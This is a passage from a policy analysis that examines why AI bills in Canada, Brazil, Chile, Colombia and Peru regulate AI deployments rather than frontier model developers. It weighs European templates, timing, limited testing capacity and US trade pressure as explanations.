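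Official explanations of the bills are better evidence. Chile's government wrote that its bill adopts a risk-based approach "similar" to the European law, and the Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia text cites a consensus among other countries for doing so. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* states that officials designed AIDA's approach to align with international norms, including the EU Act, the OECD's AI principles and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. However, the government published that document nine months after the bill, on 13 March 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Companion Document for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023). By then officials wanted to reassure companies that AIDA would fit with foreign rules, so they had a reason to stress the similarity.

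In *Brazil's AI Act*, the law firm Barbieri Advogados describes the EU Act as a primary reference for Brazilian legislators and traces several provisions to European counterparts. It notes that Brazil's data protection law also consciously followed the EU's. Some Brazilians have called the borrowing legal transplantation or even colonisation, a charge that Data Privacy Brasil (2024) examines in a study of the debate. Jose Luis Ambrosy, a Chilean lawyer interviewed by Deslandes (2026) in *Artificial intelligence*, described the Latin American agenda as a "horizontal, risk-based framework inspired by Europe".

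The drafters borrowed from Europe, and several of them admitted it. That explains why their bills have risk classes, but not why a bill written after 2023, when the EU agreed to add rules for general-purpose AI models, would have only risk classes.

### How the EU changed its own draft

*Ley de inteligencia artificial* points out that the Commission's 2021 proposal did not anticipate generative AI. The EU Act still became more than a list of uses, so an early start does not settle the form of a law.

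Governments moved first, through the Council, where the member states negotiate. The Council adopted its version of the Act on 6 December 2022, which happened to be the day the Brazilian jurists delivered their report to the Senado Federal. Its text had three new articles on general-purpose systems (4a to 4c), which officials had drafted before ChatGPT was released. The articles still depended on use, since they applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. But they show that legislators in 2022 could see the gap in the rules for general-purpose systems.

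The European Parliament went further in 2023. Its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, at first added a category for systems like ChatGPT and proposed treating AI-generated text that people could mistake for human writing as high-risk, according to IAPP's *EU Parliament considers compromise amendments to AI Act*. They were trying to fit a new product into the old scheme. By June the Parliament had instead settled on Article 28b, which put duties on the developers of foundation models regardless of how the models were used. In September Microsoft (2023) advised the negotiators to delete the Council's three articles and keep the Parliament's more targeted concept, with changes.

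Even then the outcome was uncertain. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for foundation models, initially without sanctions, according to a Euractiv report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*. Euractiv had reported on 10 November 2023 that the dispute put the whole law at risk. Two weeks later, DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) named the treatment of these models as one of two remaining sticking points. The negotiators reached a deal on 8–9 December that included the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If the three governments had prevailed, the Act would look much more like Chile's bill.

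The EU's experience shows that early drafting alone cannot explain why the Canadian and Brazilian bills regulate deployments. European legislators started earlier, with a draft that covered only uses of AI, and expanded it beyond uses while it was pending. AIDA and Bill 2338 were pending during the same months and could have been revised too.

### What Canada and Brazil changed after ChatGPT

Canadian officials responded to generative AI fairly quickly. In the companion document of March 2023, they wrote that developers of systems that generate text, audio or video would need to document and address risks of "bias or harmful content". But they still treated a model by itself as outside the bill. In their example, a university researcher who publishes a model has no duties under AIDA, partly because the model is not a complete AI system. Duties begin when a company uses the model to build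 a high-impact product.

By November the government had changed its position on models. The amendments from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada extended AIDA to machine learning models made available in trade and added the duties for general-purpose systems. They also brought the rest of the act closer to the EU's approach. They based the "high-impact" label on seven listed classes of intended use. In its rationale, the department cited the EU Act as a reason for limiting AIDA to systems already on the market or in use, for treating a substantially modified system separately and for requiring companies to have an accountability framework.

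When the minister's letter went to the Commons committee on 28 November 2023, the presidency of the Council of the European Union was still circulating *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), its note for the next round of talks. Canada could not have copied the EU's final rules for general-purpose models because negotiators had not yet agreed on any. This is the best evidence for the timing argument. AIDA's amendments may lack a compute threshold partly because the EU's arrived about ten days later.

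Still, President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October had set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which Canadian officials could have used as an example. In their rationale, they mentioned the AI Safety Summit and Canada's work on a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI systems, so they were following the discussion about advanced models. AIDA also stayed in committee for another thirteen months, long enough for the government to propose a threshold. Officials knew about frontier risks when they chose their additions, which were mostly about general-purpose systems as products.

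Brazil's Senate set up a temporary committee on 15 August 2023 to examine the jurists' work, according to the rapporteur's report (Gomes, 2024). During 2024 the committee added obligations for general-purpose AI based on "systemic risk", according to DataGuidance. The European agreement of December 2023 used the same term, but the committee gave it the narrower, rights-based definition described earlier. Zanatta and Rielli report that the committee kept the jurists' grading of duties by risk.

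An earlier version of Brazil's bill required developers of generative systems, before commercial release, to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information. Zanatta and Rielli report that the final committee text of December 2024 dropped this requirement. Neither early drafting nor copying a European model can explain why lawmakers removed a pre-release duty two years after ChatGPT came out. The deleted text didn't mention weapons or loss of control, so Brazil had considered a broader rule for developers without proposing one specifically about frontier risks.

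The Senate also added payment for copyright holders and replaced a single central regulator with a network of existing authorities. Since it could change the bill this much, it could also have copied the EU's compute threshold.

### The bills that came later

Most AI legislation in Latin America began after ChatGPT. Gutiérrez and Hurtado count 716 laws, bills and other legal instruments on AI in the region up to July 2026, and more than 80 percent of them started in 2023 or later. The yearly number never exceeded 38 before 2023, then rose to 156 that year and 216 in 2024. The count includes narrow measures, such as changes to criminal codes, so it provides little direct evidence about frontier rules. Still, early drafting is unlikely to explain why bills across the region as a whole regulate deployments rather than frontier developers.

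ChatGPT's release may be the wrong date to test against, though, because legislators could not borrow a rule for frontier developers until one had been written. By this stricter test, the relevant dates are June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted Article 28b, and December 2023, when the EU reached its agreement.

Chile's government bill of May 2024 does not support the timing argument, whether its drafters worked from the final EU Act or an earlier version. They knew that a final text existed, because they described the Act as "adopted" in March 2024. However, they probably used the version the European Parliament amended in June 2023, or a summary of it. The message sent with the bill expresses particular concern about systems that assess people's emotions in criminal law enforcement, border management, workplaces and schools. The Parliament's version banned emotion recognition in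 the same four settings, while the final Act bans it only in workplaces and schools. The Parliament's version also contained duties for foundation models, which Chile's bill lacks.

Colombia and Peru could both have consulted the finished text of the EU AI Act. Colombia's ministries filed Bill 043 in late July 2025, when the Act had been law for almost a year and its duties for general-purpose models were days from taking effect. Published accounts of the bill mention no rule for frontier developers. Peru completed its regulation in September 2025, with three risk classes that Gutiérrez and Hurtado call a simplified variant of the European scheme.

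Canada's C-34, introduced in June 2026, doesn't use the European risk classes, so the EU's list of uses can't explain why the bill has no capability threshold. C-34 is based on Bill C-63, an earlier proposal on social media, which it broadens to cover chatbots, according to BLG (2026).

That month, the Canadian government gave model evaluation to another body, the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Its AI strategy commits $50 million to expanding the institute, which would track emerging risks and evaluate models, according to Legal 500. AI safety institutes study and test advanced models, usually without power to regulate them. Ottawa appears to have decided that it should fund the testing of frontier models but did not need to make it a legal duty for developers. In insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety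 Canada called C-34 a good first step and said its effect would depend heavily on the details.

### Did the template persist, or did drafters choose it?

A defender of the inheritance view can reply that drafters keep using a template after circumstances change, because amending a text is easier than starting again. Once people know the EU Act as "the law with four risk levels", they copy those levels. Chile offers some support for this. Danielle Zaror, a Chilean law academic, said at the 2026 seminar that the government wrote its 2024 text to redirect a motion already moving through Congress. That motion followed the Commission's 2021 proposal. The government's message summarises the EU Act as four risk levels and leaves out its chapter on general-purpose models.

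Zaror spoke of "regulatory anxiety", meaning that officials felt pressure to act after the EU did, without necessarily understanding what they were regulating. Mejía saw a similar pattern in Peru. Gutiérrez and Hurtado connect this to "institutional mimicry", the practice of importing a foreign policy without the institutions that support it. These are experienced observers, but they were giving their judgement at a seminar, and none produced a drafter's note or email showing that officials had copied the classes without considering the rest.

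Such documents would help to show whether the template merely persisted or officials chose to leave frontier rules out. If it merely persisted, the files should show officials working from old texts or secondhand summaries, with no discussion of the general-purpose chapter. Leftovers from superseded European drafts, such as Chile's list of settings for emotion recognition, suggest that this happened. If officials made a choice, the files should contain an option that somebody considered and rejected, preferably with reasons. An amendment that legislators voted down, or a duty that they wrote and then deleted, would be good evidence of a choice.

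By this standard, the public record suggests that Canada and Brazil chose to regulate deployments. The companion document states that AIDA's aim was to "regulate the most powerful uses of this technology" without needlessly singling out AI developers. Officials wrote this after ChatGPT's release, and it is a reason to prefer deployment rules. Brazil also chose to delete the duty on generative AI developers, although the deletion alone doesn't show why.

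Chile is the strongest example of a bill that kept an early European model, but its drafters also knew about the safety commitments that American frontier companies had made in 2023. They may have read about frontier rules and decided that Chile didn't need them. The published accounts of Colombia's bill have too little detail to show whether the same explanation applies there. The bill's text doesn't settle the question either, because a list of risk classes looks the same whether a ministry copied it in a hurry or adopted it after comparing several models.

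Chile may soon provide a better test of this view. If the Kast government's replacement text, which draws on American and Singaporean approaches, also has no rule for frontier developers, the European template will be a poor explanation for the lack of such rules.

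## The view that there were no laboratories to regulate and no capacity to do it

A drafter who had read the whole EU AI Act could still have had practical reasons to leave out its rules for model developers. Legislatures usually write rules for companies they can inspect, and almost nobody trains frontier models in Canada or Latin America. Testing such models also takes specialists, computing power and access to the models, which regulators there mostly lack. The two reasons are linked because a country without frontier laboratories has few people who know how to test frontier models.

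The facts behind both arguments are mostly right, especially for Latin America. But the arguments explain less than they seem to, because the bills already cover foreign companies and give regulators with few staff a lot of other work.

### Where companies train the most capable models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the notable AI models released in 2025, using a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI selects models for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation. The United States had 50 such models, China 30 and South Korea 5. Canada had one, as did France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. No Latin American country appears in the chart, but it shows only selected places, so one or two may have had a model. The count probably overstates how many countries have a frontier developer, because "notable" is a looser standard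 than "frontier".

Computing power is concentrated in the same two countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's model database as of August 2026, attributes nearly all the compute used to train frontier models to the United States and China.

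The location of the chips doesn't determine who controls the models, though. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) distinguishes activities linked to companies headquartered in a country from foreign-owned activities on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern. A government's options depend partly on which kind of link it has, but neither kind gives it control. Chile, for example, could inspect an American company's data centre near Santiago and still have no say over a model the company trained in Texas.

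### Cohere and Latam-GPT

Cohere, a Toronto company that builds models for businesses and governments, is the closest thing to a frontier developer in any of the five countries. Its Command A+ model scored 37 on a general index of ability in May 2026, level with Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026). Artificial Analysis' later profile, *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Command A+*, gives the model 13, apparently on a revised scale, compared with a median of 19 for open models of similar size. VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* also ranks it behind the latest Chinese open models on general indexes and complex coding tasks.

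Cohere's training compute can be roughly compared with the legal thresholds. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Cohere's Command A+ has 218 billion parameters but uses only 25 billion per token. Cohere would have had to train it on about 67 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and on ten times as many to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI's index. If Cohere used 20 trillion, training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. This estimate leaves out later training that teaches the model to reason, so the true figure may be higher.

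Latam-GPT is much further from the frontier. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, leads this regional project, which aims to reduce the linguistic and cultural biases of existing models (Linna, *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, 2026). About 60 institutions in 15 countries took part, and the training data comes to more than 300 billion tokens in Spanish and Portuguese (TeleSemana, *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure*, 2026). By the same formula, a model trained once on 300 billion tokens would need more than 5 trillion parameters to reach the EU threshold, several times the largest counts that developers have disclosed. If CENIA built on an existing model, this calculation does not include the compute used to train that model.

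Microsoft is giving Latam-GPT US$250,000 in cloud credits until February 2027, the sum mentioned in the headline of the TeleSemana article. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 specialised chips, according to *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (Escobar, 2026). Even at a low price of US$2.50 an hour for each chip, Microsoft's credits would run that many chips for one hour. The credits are only part of Latam-GPT's resources, but CENIA isn't trying to close this gap. In an interview in *Inteligencia artificial* (Bove, 2026), its head, Rodrigo Durán, explained why the centre does not seek to compete with other initiatives.

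### "We cannot own every layer"

At a Senate committee hearing on 30 April 2026, Alexandra Dassa, an executive at the Canadian business software company Coveo, made the economic case against pursuing frontier models (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). She described AI as a stack of technologies and said Canada "cannot own every layer". She said frontier models would need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, which she called "clearly prohibitive". She thought Canada should instead control its data, networks and computing infrastructure, and get its companies to adopt AI quickly.

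Dassa was talking about where to invest, and it doesn't follow that Canada should leave frontier developers unregulated. Canada has no aircraft manufacturer that rivals Boeing, but it still certifies the Boeings its airlines fly. Her company also sells AI software to other businesses, so it would benefit from the government purchases and faster adoption she recommended.

Senator Sharon Burey asked how Canada could lead on trust and security without a foothold in frontier models. John Menezes, who runs Bell Canada's cybersecurity business, answered that Canada could lead without one. He said that whoever deploys a model in Canada must add guardrails, wherever the model comes from, so that it refuses, for example, to explain how to build an improvised explosive device. Dassa agreed and later added that safety depends on how organisations deploy AI as well as how developers build it.

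This is the best argument in the testimony for regulating deployments in a country without laboratories, because a Canadian inspector can reach the bank or hospital that installs a model. But it only works when people use the model through a Canadian organisation. Bell's guardrails don't protect someone who opens an American chatbot at home, or who downloads a model and removes its safeguards. Menezes was not confident in the guardrails either. When another senator asked whether people could control AI that was moving so fast, he replied, "I don't believe so", and said that even the builders do not know how their models will behave.

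### Rules for developers in other countries

Chile's government bill, the amended AIDA and C-34 all cover foreign companies that supply people in the country, so they give little support to the idea that legislators regulate only companies that can be inspected in person. The drafters could have asked the same foreign companies for test results on dangerous abilities.

A defender of the absence argument can reply that sending a foreign company a demand is easier than enforcing it. A regulator in Lima can fine a company or order it to withdraw a product, but it can't visit the laboratory, question the engineers or check that the model on sale is the one that was tested. The company may also decide that a small market isn't worth the effort of complying. Brazil and Canada have more leverage than Chile or Peru, because losing their customers would hurt a developer more. A rule based on market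 access also misses any model that the developer keeps for its own use, and loss of control might begin with such a model.

These limits are real, but most also affect deployment rules. Peru's inspectors, for example, would struggle to check how a foreign company trained a hiring tool that a Peruvian employer rents.

The lack of domestic laboratories could also lead a legislature worried about hampering its own industry to prefer a frontier rule. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would at present impose no costs on any company in Bogotá or São Paulo, whereas duties for high-risk systems apply to local start-ups, banks and clinics. A plausible reply is that local companies and their customers come to hearings to argue about the rules that affect them, so few people ask for a rule that would apply to no local company. That would better explain why legislators might leave out a frontier rule than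 why they might reject one.

### Canada's stake in Cohere

The argument that there were no laboratories to regulate is weakest in Canada. It became weaker still on 29 October 2026, when the government committed up to C$1.6 billion to buying shares in Cohere, alongside Nvidia, Bell and other investors. The government expects Cohere to develop "far more advanced models" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). The whole financing round could reach $7 billion (Potter, *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise*, 2026). Six months earlier, Dassa had advised the government in her testimony to leave something close to this layer to others.

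Cohere must spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, and in November it put its total Canadian spending on research and infrastructure at more than C$4 billion through 2031. About 3,200 Nvidia H100 chips running for three months at 40 percent of their peak speed would perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take about 32,000 chips. Cohere can afford the smaller number, so it could well train a model above the EU threshold before a new Canadian law took effect. The frontier will have advanced further by then, and Cohere may still be well behind it.

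In the argument's defence, AIDA's drafters knew none of this in 2022 or 2023. Cohere was then a smaller company that had signed the government's voluntary code, and a rule written mostly for one promising Canadian start-up would have been hard to win support for. The investment is more useful as a test of what Ottawa does once it has a laboratory.

So far the Canadian government has relied on an agreement with Cohere. It will pay in stages and receive regular reports on the company's commitments, which include keeping its headquarters in Canada, creating 1,000 technical jobs and continuing to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Conditions like these may give the government more detailed control over a single company than a statute would, and sooner. But the published condition on safety doesn't specify any tests, and the agreement doesn't bind other developers. Canada also now has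 a financial interest in a company with its own views on AI regulation.

### What one serious evaluation requires

The capacity argument depends on how hard it is to test a frontier model, for example to find out whether it substantially helps someone with little training make a biological weapon.

Biologists first have to break the work down into steps, find the steps where people usually fail, and design harmless tasks that need the same skills. They should also decide in advance what result would count as dangerous, because a developer with a release date will otherwise be tempted to explain a bad result away. Some of these tasks are themselves sensitive, so the staff may need security clearance.

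To test a model properly, the evaluator also needs a version without safeguards, permission to run it thousands of times and enough time before release for the result to matter, all of which only the developer can provide. The public version will refuse many of the questions, which shows that its safeguards work on those questions but not whether the model could answer them without safeguards. An AI safety institute usually gets the access it needs by agreement, and a regulator could get it through a legal power to demand it.

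The evaluator also has to get the model's best performance by giving it suitable tools, trying many prompts and letting it work for hours on longer tasks. Otherwise, a dangerous model can look safe. Testing this thoroughly takes skilled engineers and a good deal of computing power.

Automated tests measure what the model can do, but to measure how much it helps a person, the evaluator would run a trial in which some volunteers have the model and others have only the internet. Suppose 10 percent of people succeed at a task without the model and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 25 percent. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power), the trial needs about 100 people in each group. If the task takes each person a week in a laboratory, the trial needs about 200 weeks of supervised work for one task and one model.

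Finally, another team has to attack the safeguards on the version the developer plans to release, and repeat the work when the model changes. A cyber evaluation needs different experts and an isolated network instead of a laboratory. Evaluators also use faster methods, such as a set of computer-marked questions, which takes days instead of months and may be enough to show that a weak model isn't worth a full trial.

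### What the regulators and institutes have

The UK AI Security Institute is the usual model for a public body that does this work. The British government started it in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It still relies mostly on developers to give it access voluntarily.

The 2026 strategy gave Canada's AI Safety Institute C$50 million, which would be C$10 million a year if spread over the strategy's five years. Ottawa had already announced C$50 million over five years for the institute in 2024. Together they come to about C$20 million a year, roughly a sixth of the British institute's budget. That could pay for a few serious evaluations a year, or a share in other institutes' work, but not for testing every frontier model.

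Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, mainly enforces the privacy law in a country of more than 200 million people, and since March 2026 it has also enforced a law protecting children online. Its direct experience of testing AI comes from a sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out products under the regulator's supervision. TozziniFreire reports that the sandbox has three participants, which work on railway management, medical AI and the security of autonomous agents, and that a University of São Paulo research centre is also taking part. The first cycle began in March 2026 and focused mainly on setting up test environments and mapping the technical, legal and operational difficulties. The third company's work is fairly close to the concerns about frontier models, but supervising a company that protects AI agents is very different from testing whether a model can build a weapon.

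Chile's data protection agency, which would receive reports of serious incidents under the government's AI bill, is newer still. The 2024 data protection law created it with a three-member board and set the new regime to begin on 1 December 2026. An agency at this stage has to hire staff and answer its first complaints before it can consider frontier models.

Andrea Saffie, a Chilean lawyer whom Deslandes interviewed, applied the capacity argument to European-style laws in general. She warned that duties on risk governance, documentation, testing and incident reporting "can strain regulators with limited resources" and small companies, and may push innovation into the informal sector. Chile, Brazil and Colombia still wrote such duties into their bills for high-risk systems. If limited capacity had decided what went into the bills, we would expect these duties to have been left out too. Chile's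 earlier bill, 15869-19, is an even clearer example because it required a small, mostly unpaid commission to approve every AI system.

Canada's limited testing capacity partly reflects its priorities. The government's planned stake in Cohere is up to 32 times the C$50 million for the safety institute, although the government may one day sell the shares. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero to develop safe AI, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). When a journalist asked Solomon, the AI minister, whether AI poses an existential risk, he said that the government takes all risks seriously and pointed to the institute. Canada can raise such sums and has one of the field's best-known safety researchers in Montreal, so it could build a larger testing team if it wanted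 one.

### Whether a law can create its own capacity

Few regulators have the staff for a new job before a law assigns it. Canada's pending bills would create a commission to enforce them, and Solomon promised "a regulator with teeth", as *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (2026) reports. AIDA would also have created an AI and Data Commissioner. In September 2025, Brazil's government made the ANPD a full regulatory agency with 200 new specialist posts on the same day it signed the law on children's online safety. Legislators who wanted to regulate frontier developers could have provided for testing staff in the same bill.

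Legislation can create posts faster than governments can fill them. Few people can test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and the laboratories pay them far more than a Brazilian or Canadian public salary. If a law takes effect before the regulator has hired enough of them, it may have to approve models it doesn't understand. This is a good reason to phase the duties in, as Peru's regulation does for other kinds of AI, but a less convincing reason to have none, particularly in Canada, where AIDA's timetable would have left years for hiring.

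The government doesn't have to do the testing itself. California makes large frontier developers publish their own frameworks for catastrophic risk, and the amended AIDA would have had a qualified third party check compliance. A rule requiring developers to test for weapons uplift and submit the results would need only a handful of people to read the reports. Critics can fairly object that such a small office would depend on what developers chose to tell it and might miss a badly designed test. But even this weak check would give the government information that none of these bills clearly requires developers to hand over.

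### The staff that deployment rules need

The capacity argument also depends on deployment rules being easier to enforce, which is doubtful. By Stanford HAI's count, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of about 95 notable models in 2025. A developer rule with a high compute threshold might cover a dozen companies worldwide. Bill 2338's high-risk categories cover any Brazilian employer that screens applicants with AI, along with banks, schools, courts and police forces. The ANPD's three-company sandbox suggests that even a few deployments can take up a lot of a regulator's attention.

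Supporters of deployment rules reasonably answer that a regulator doesn't have to examine every system, because companies assess their own risks and the authorities step in after a complaint or an incident. The work also suits existing institutions. Brazil's medical council can judge whether a doctor relied too much on a diagnostic tool, and the country's securities commission created a financial technology division in July 2026 whose tasks include work on guidelines for advanced computational tools. Neither body needs the virology expertise that a frontier evaluation can require. One deployment case therefore costs much less than one frontier evaluation, even if regulating deployments costs more in total.

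Staff skills may matter more than staff numbers. A data protection authority that hires twenty more lawyers can handle more complaints about unfair loan refusals, but it still can't test how much a model would help someone build a weapon. This would explain why no Latin American bill asks a national agency to run such tests, but not why the bills leave out the less demanding option of requiring developers to run the tests and report the results.

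## The view that dependence on the United States and industry pressure narrowed the bills

A government would have spent little on requiring foreign developers to test their models and report the results, but it may have held back because it feared how the developers or the US government would respond. Canadian and Latin American companies mostly build on American models and run them on American cloud services, and many sell to American customers, so their governments have a lot to lose in a dispute.

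Industry lobbying on the AI bills and American pressure over technology rules are both easy to document, but there is much less evidence that either kept rules for frontier developers out of the bills.

### How dependence could shape a bill

A company that dislikes a rule can withdraw its service. Meta did this in August 2023, when it blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead of paying publishers under the Online News Act. A frontier developer could delay a new model in any country that demanded test results before release, and local firms that build on the model would press their government to drop the requirement. A cloud company could put its next data centre in another country. The US government can also impose tariffs, which hurt lumber and steel exporters who have no stake in AI.

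Frontier rules are more likely than deployment rules to provoke American tariffs. In *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks* (Karadeglija, 2026), Steve Verheul, formerly Canada's chief trade negotiator, says that the United States regards policies aimed at big technology companies as discriminatory, and that non-discriminatory policies are hard to design when so many of the largest companies are American. A rule for developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would name no country, but nearly every company it covered would be American or Chinese. A rule on hiring tools, by contrast, covers every employer in São Paulo as well as their American suppliers. A government that feared retaliation would therefore have a reason to regulate deployments, as the Canadian and Brazilian bills do.

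American trade law also sets a low bar for retaliation. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) act against foreign practices that are "unreasonable" and burden US commerce. A practice can be unreasonable without breaching any treaty, as USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) explains. The Consumer Technology Association, a US trade group, has already argued in *CTA Comments on USTR Section 301 Investigation on Brazil* (2025) that the numerical size thresholds in a Brazilian competition proposal could discriminate against US firms. The association could easily make the same argument about a compute threshold in an AI bill.

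Canada could answer that it was copying California. That defence has weakened since December 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an order to block American states from regulating AI (The Canadian Press, *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy*, 2025).

### Vance's Paris speech and Carney's change of tone

On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also said the administration was troubled that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology firms (Madhani and Adamson, 2025, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*). *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) describes the speech as a rebuke to Europe.

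Justin Trudeau was in the audience, but AIDA had died five weeks earlier, so the speech can't have caused that. The government's tone did change after Mark Carney replaced Trudeau in March. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, the new AI minister, promised not to "over-index" on regulation and said Canada would not "go it alone" with its own solution. He still described Bill C-27 as "not gone", according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. By December he planned to bring back the privacy part of the bill without its broad AI rules.

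Heidi Tworek, a historian at the University of British Columbia, told The Canadian Press that the Trump administration's attitude made regulation harder to pass, but that Carney's government was also more concerned with innovation. Paul Samson, who runs the Centre for International Governance Innovation, told the news agency that Canada was "a little bit shy" because of Trump and the American technology companies. He was talking about Canada's role in international diplomacy, for example on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, so his remark is only indirect evidence about domestic law.

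Solomon gave an economic reason for dropping AIDA, telling an audience in Paris in June 2025 that he feared other states would "leapfrog ahead of us". Wanting growth and fearing tariffs would both lead a minister to drop the bill, and his public statements don't show which mattered more. He has also kept some distance from Washington. In December 2025 he signed AI agreements with Germany, the UK and the EU, and said he was looking for a "sweet spot" between European over-regulation and the approach of the United States and China.

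### Canada's digital services tax

The best evidence that American pressure can undo a Canadian law comes from the 3 percent tax Canada enacted in June 2024 on some of the revenue of large online companies, backdated to January 2022. The Biden administration requested formal consultations that August, according to USTR text reproduced in Freezenet's *Online Streaming Act, Online News Act Called Out*. So the United States was already resisting Canadian technology policy before Trump returned to office.

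On Friday 27 June 2025, Trump ended all trade talks with Canada because of its digital services tax, as Bloomberg's *Canada Drops Tax That Infuriated Trump to Restart Talks* (2025) reports. Two days later, one day before the first payments were due, Canada gave in and said it would repeal the tax. François-Philippe Champagne, who had sent Parliament the AIDA amendments in 2023 and was by then finance minister, announced the decision. Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025) describes the decision as support for the negotiations and does not mention AI. Parliament approved the repeal in March 2026.

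Canada's digital services tax resembled a compute threshold in that it applied only to companies above a certain size. The cutoff was €750 million in worldwide revenue, so the tax mostly affected American companies. Officials who saw it dropped within a weekend would have had good reason to hesitate before proposing another rule that singled out large, mostly American companies. But the tax would have cost those companies several years of back payments, while a duty to report test results would cost a frontier developer very little. The US government might not have fought a reporting duty as hard.

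### The US trade investigation of Brazil

USTR opened its investigation of Brazil on 15 July 2025, at Trump's direction. The digital part of the notice covers court orders against social media companies, limits on sending personal data abroad and electronic payments. It does not mention AI regulation, although Bill 2338 had passed Brazil's Senate seven months earlier.

American companies tried to get the AI bill included in the investigation. In August 2025 the Consumer Technology Association urged USTR to use the investigation as leverage against a list of Brazilian measures, including the bill, which it misnumbered as 2238/2023. The association complained that the bill labels too many systems as high-risk, fails to distinguish companies that build AI from those that use it, and makes developers pay for copyrighted training material. It also objected that developers of general-purpose models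 would have to comply in full even when customers used the models for low-risk purposes.

That complaint about general-purpose models is close to a request for deployment rules, since it implies that a developer's duties should depend on how a model is used. It is good evidence of what the industry prefers, but it came eight months after the Senate had settled its text, and the Chamber of Deputies has not yet voted on any change.

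USTR did not take up the request. In June 2026 it ruled against Brazil, but its digital findings concerned content-removal orders and Pix, the central bank's payment system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the United States Trade Representative determined content removal orders* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose funders include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, raised the issue again in its comments. CCIA (2026) listed "burdensome AI regulation" among the remaining barriers and acknowledged that the ruling had not addressed them. On 15 July USTR (2026) announced a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods, again without mentioning AI.

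At about the same time, the Chamber put off its vote on Bill 2338 until after the October elections. The tariff dispute may have made some deputies reluctant to pass a law that American companies disliked, but the vote planned for 27 May had already been delayed before USTR ruled.

### The North American trade agreement and its 2026 review

When Canadian officials drafted AIDA, Canada was already bound by its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico (USMCA, or CUSMA in Canada), which took effect in July 2020. Chapter 19 of the agreement limits how the three governments may regulate digital trade. Jayapal (2025), a Democratic member of the US Congress, argues that technology companies lobbied for the chapter to escape regulation.

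Chapter 19 has no article on AI. The closest provision is Article 19.16, which stops a government from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling software in the country. It makes an exception for regulators conducting a specific investigation or inspection. AIDA's audit power, which required reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, would probably have fitted that exception. A developer can also test whether its own model helps people build weapons, and report the results without showing anyone its code, so the chapter left room for a rule on frontier developers.

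CUSMA, the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, came up for its first joint review on 1 July 2026. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Review of the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* mentions AI among the changes that the three countries could adapt the agreement to. But the American demands were about other issues. Global News reported that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, told members of Congress in December 2025 that the review depended on issues such as dairy, provincial bans on American alcohol and Canada's streaming and online news laws. The United States declined to renew at the review. Blakes' *U.S. Declines to Renew CUSMA at First Joint Review* (2026) explains that the agreement remains in force until at least July 2036, with annual reviews.

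Separate talks on tariffs came close to a deal in August. Greer said the deal would include "digital trade alignment" (Appleton, 2026, *They Already Had Almost Everything*), a phrase broad enough to cover AI rules. The talks collapsed on 21 August after a late American demand about streaming content. Geist (2026) argues in *Culture Off the Table?* that digital alignment had not been a major source of contention, which suggests that Canada had accepted much of it. When an industry group sent US negotiators its list of complaints in November, streaming and news laws were still among the main targets (Collins, 2026, *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators*).

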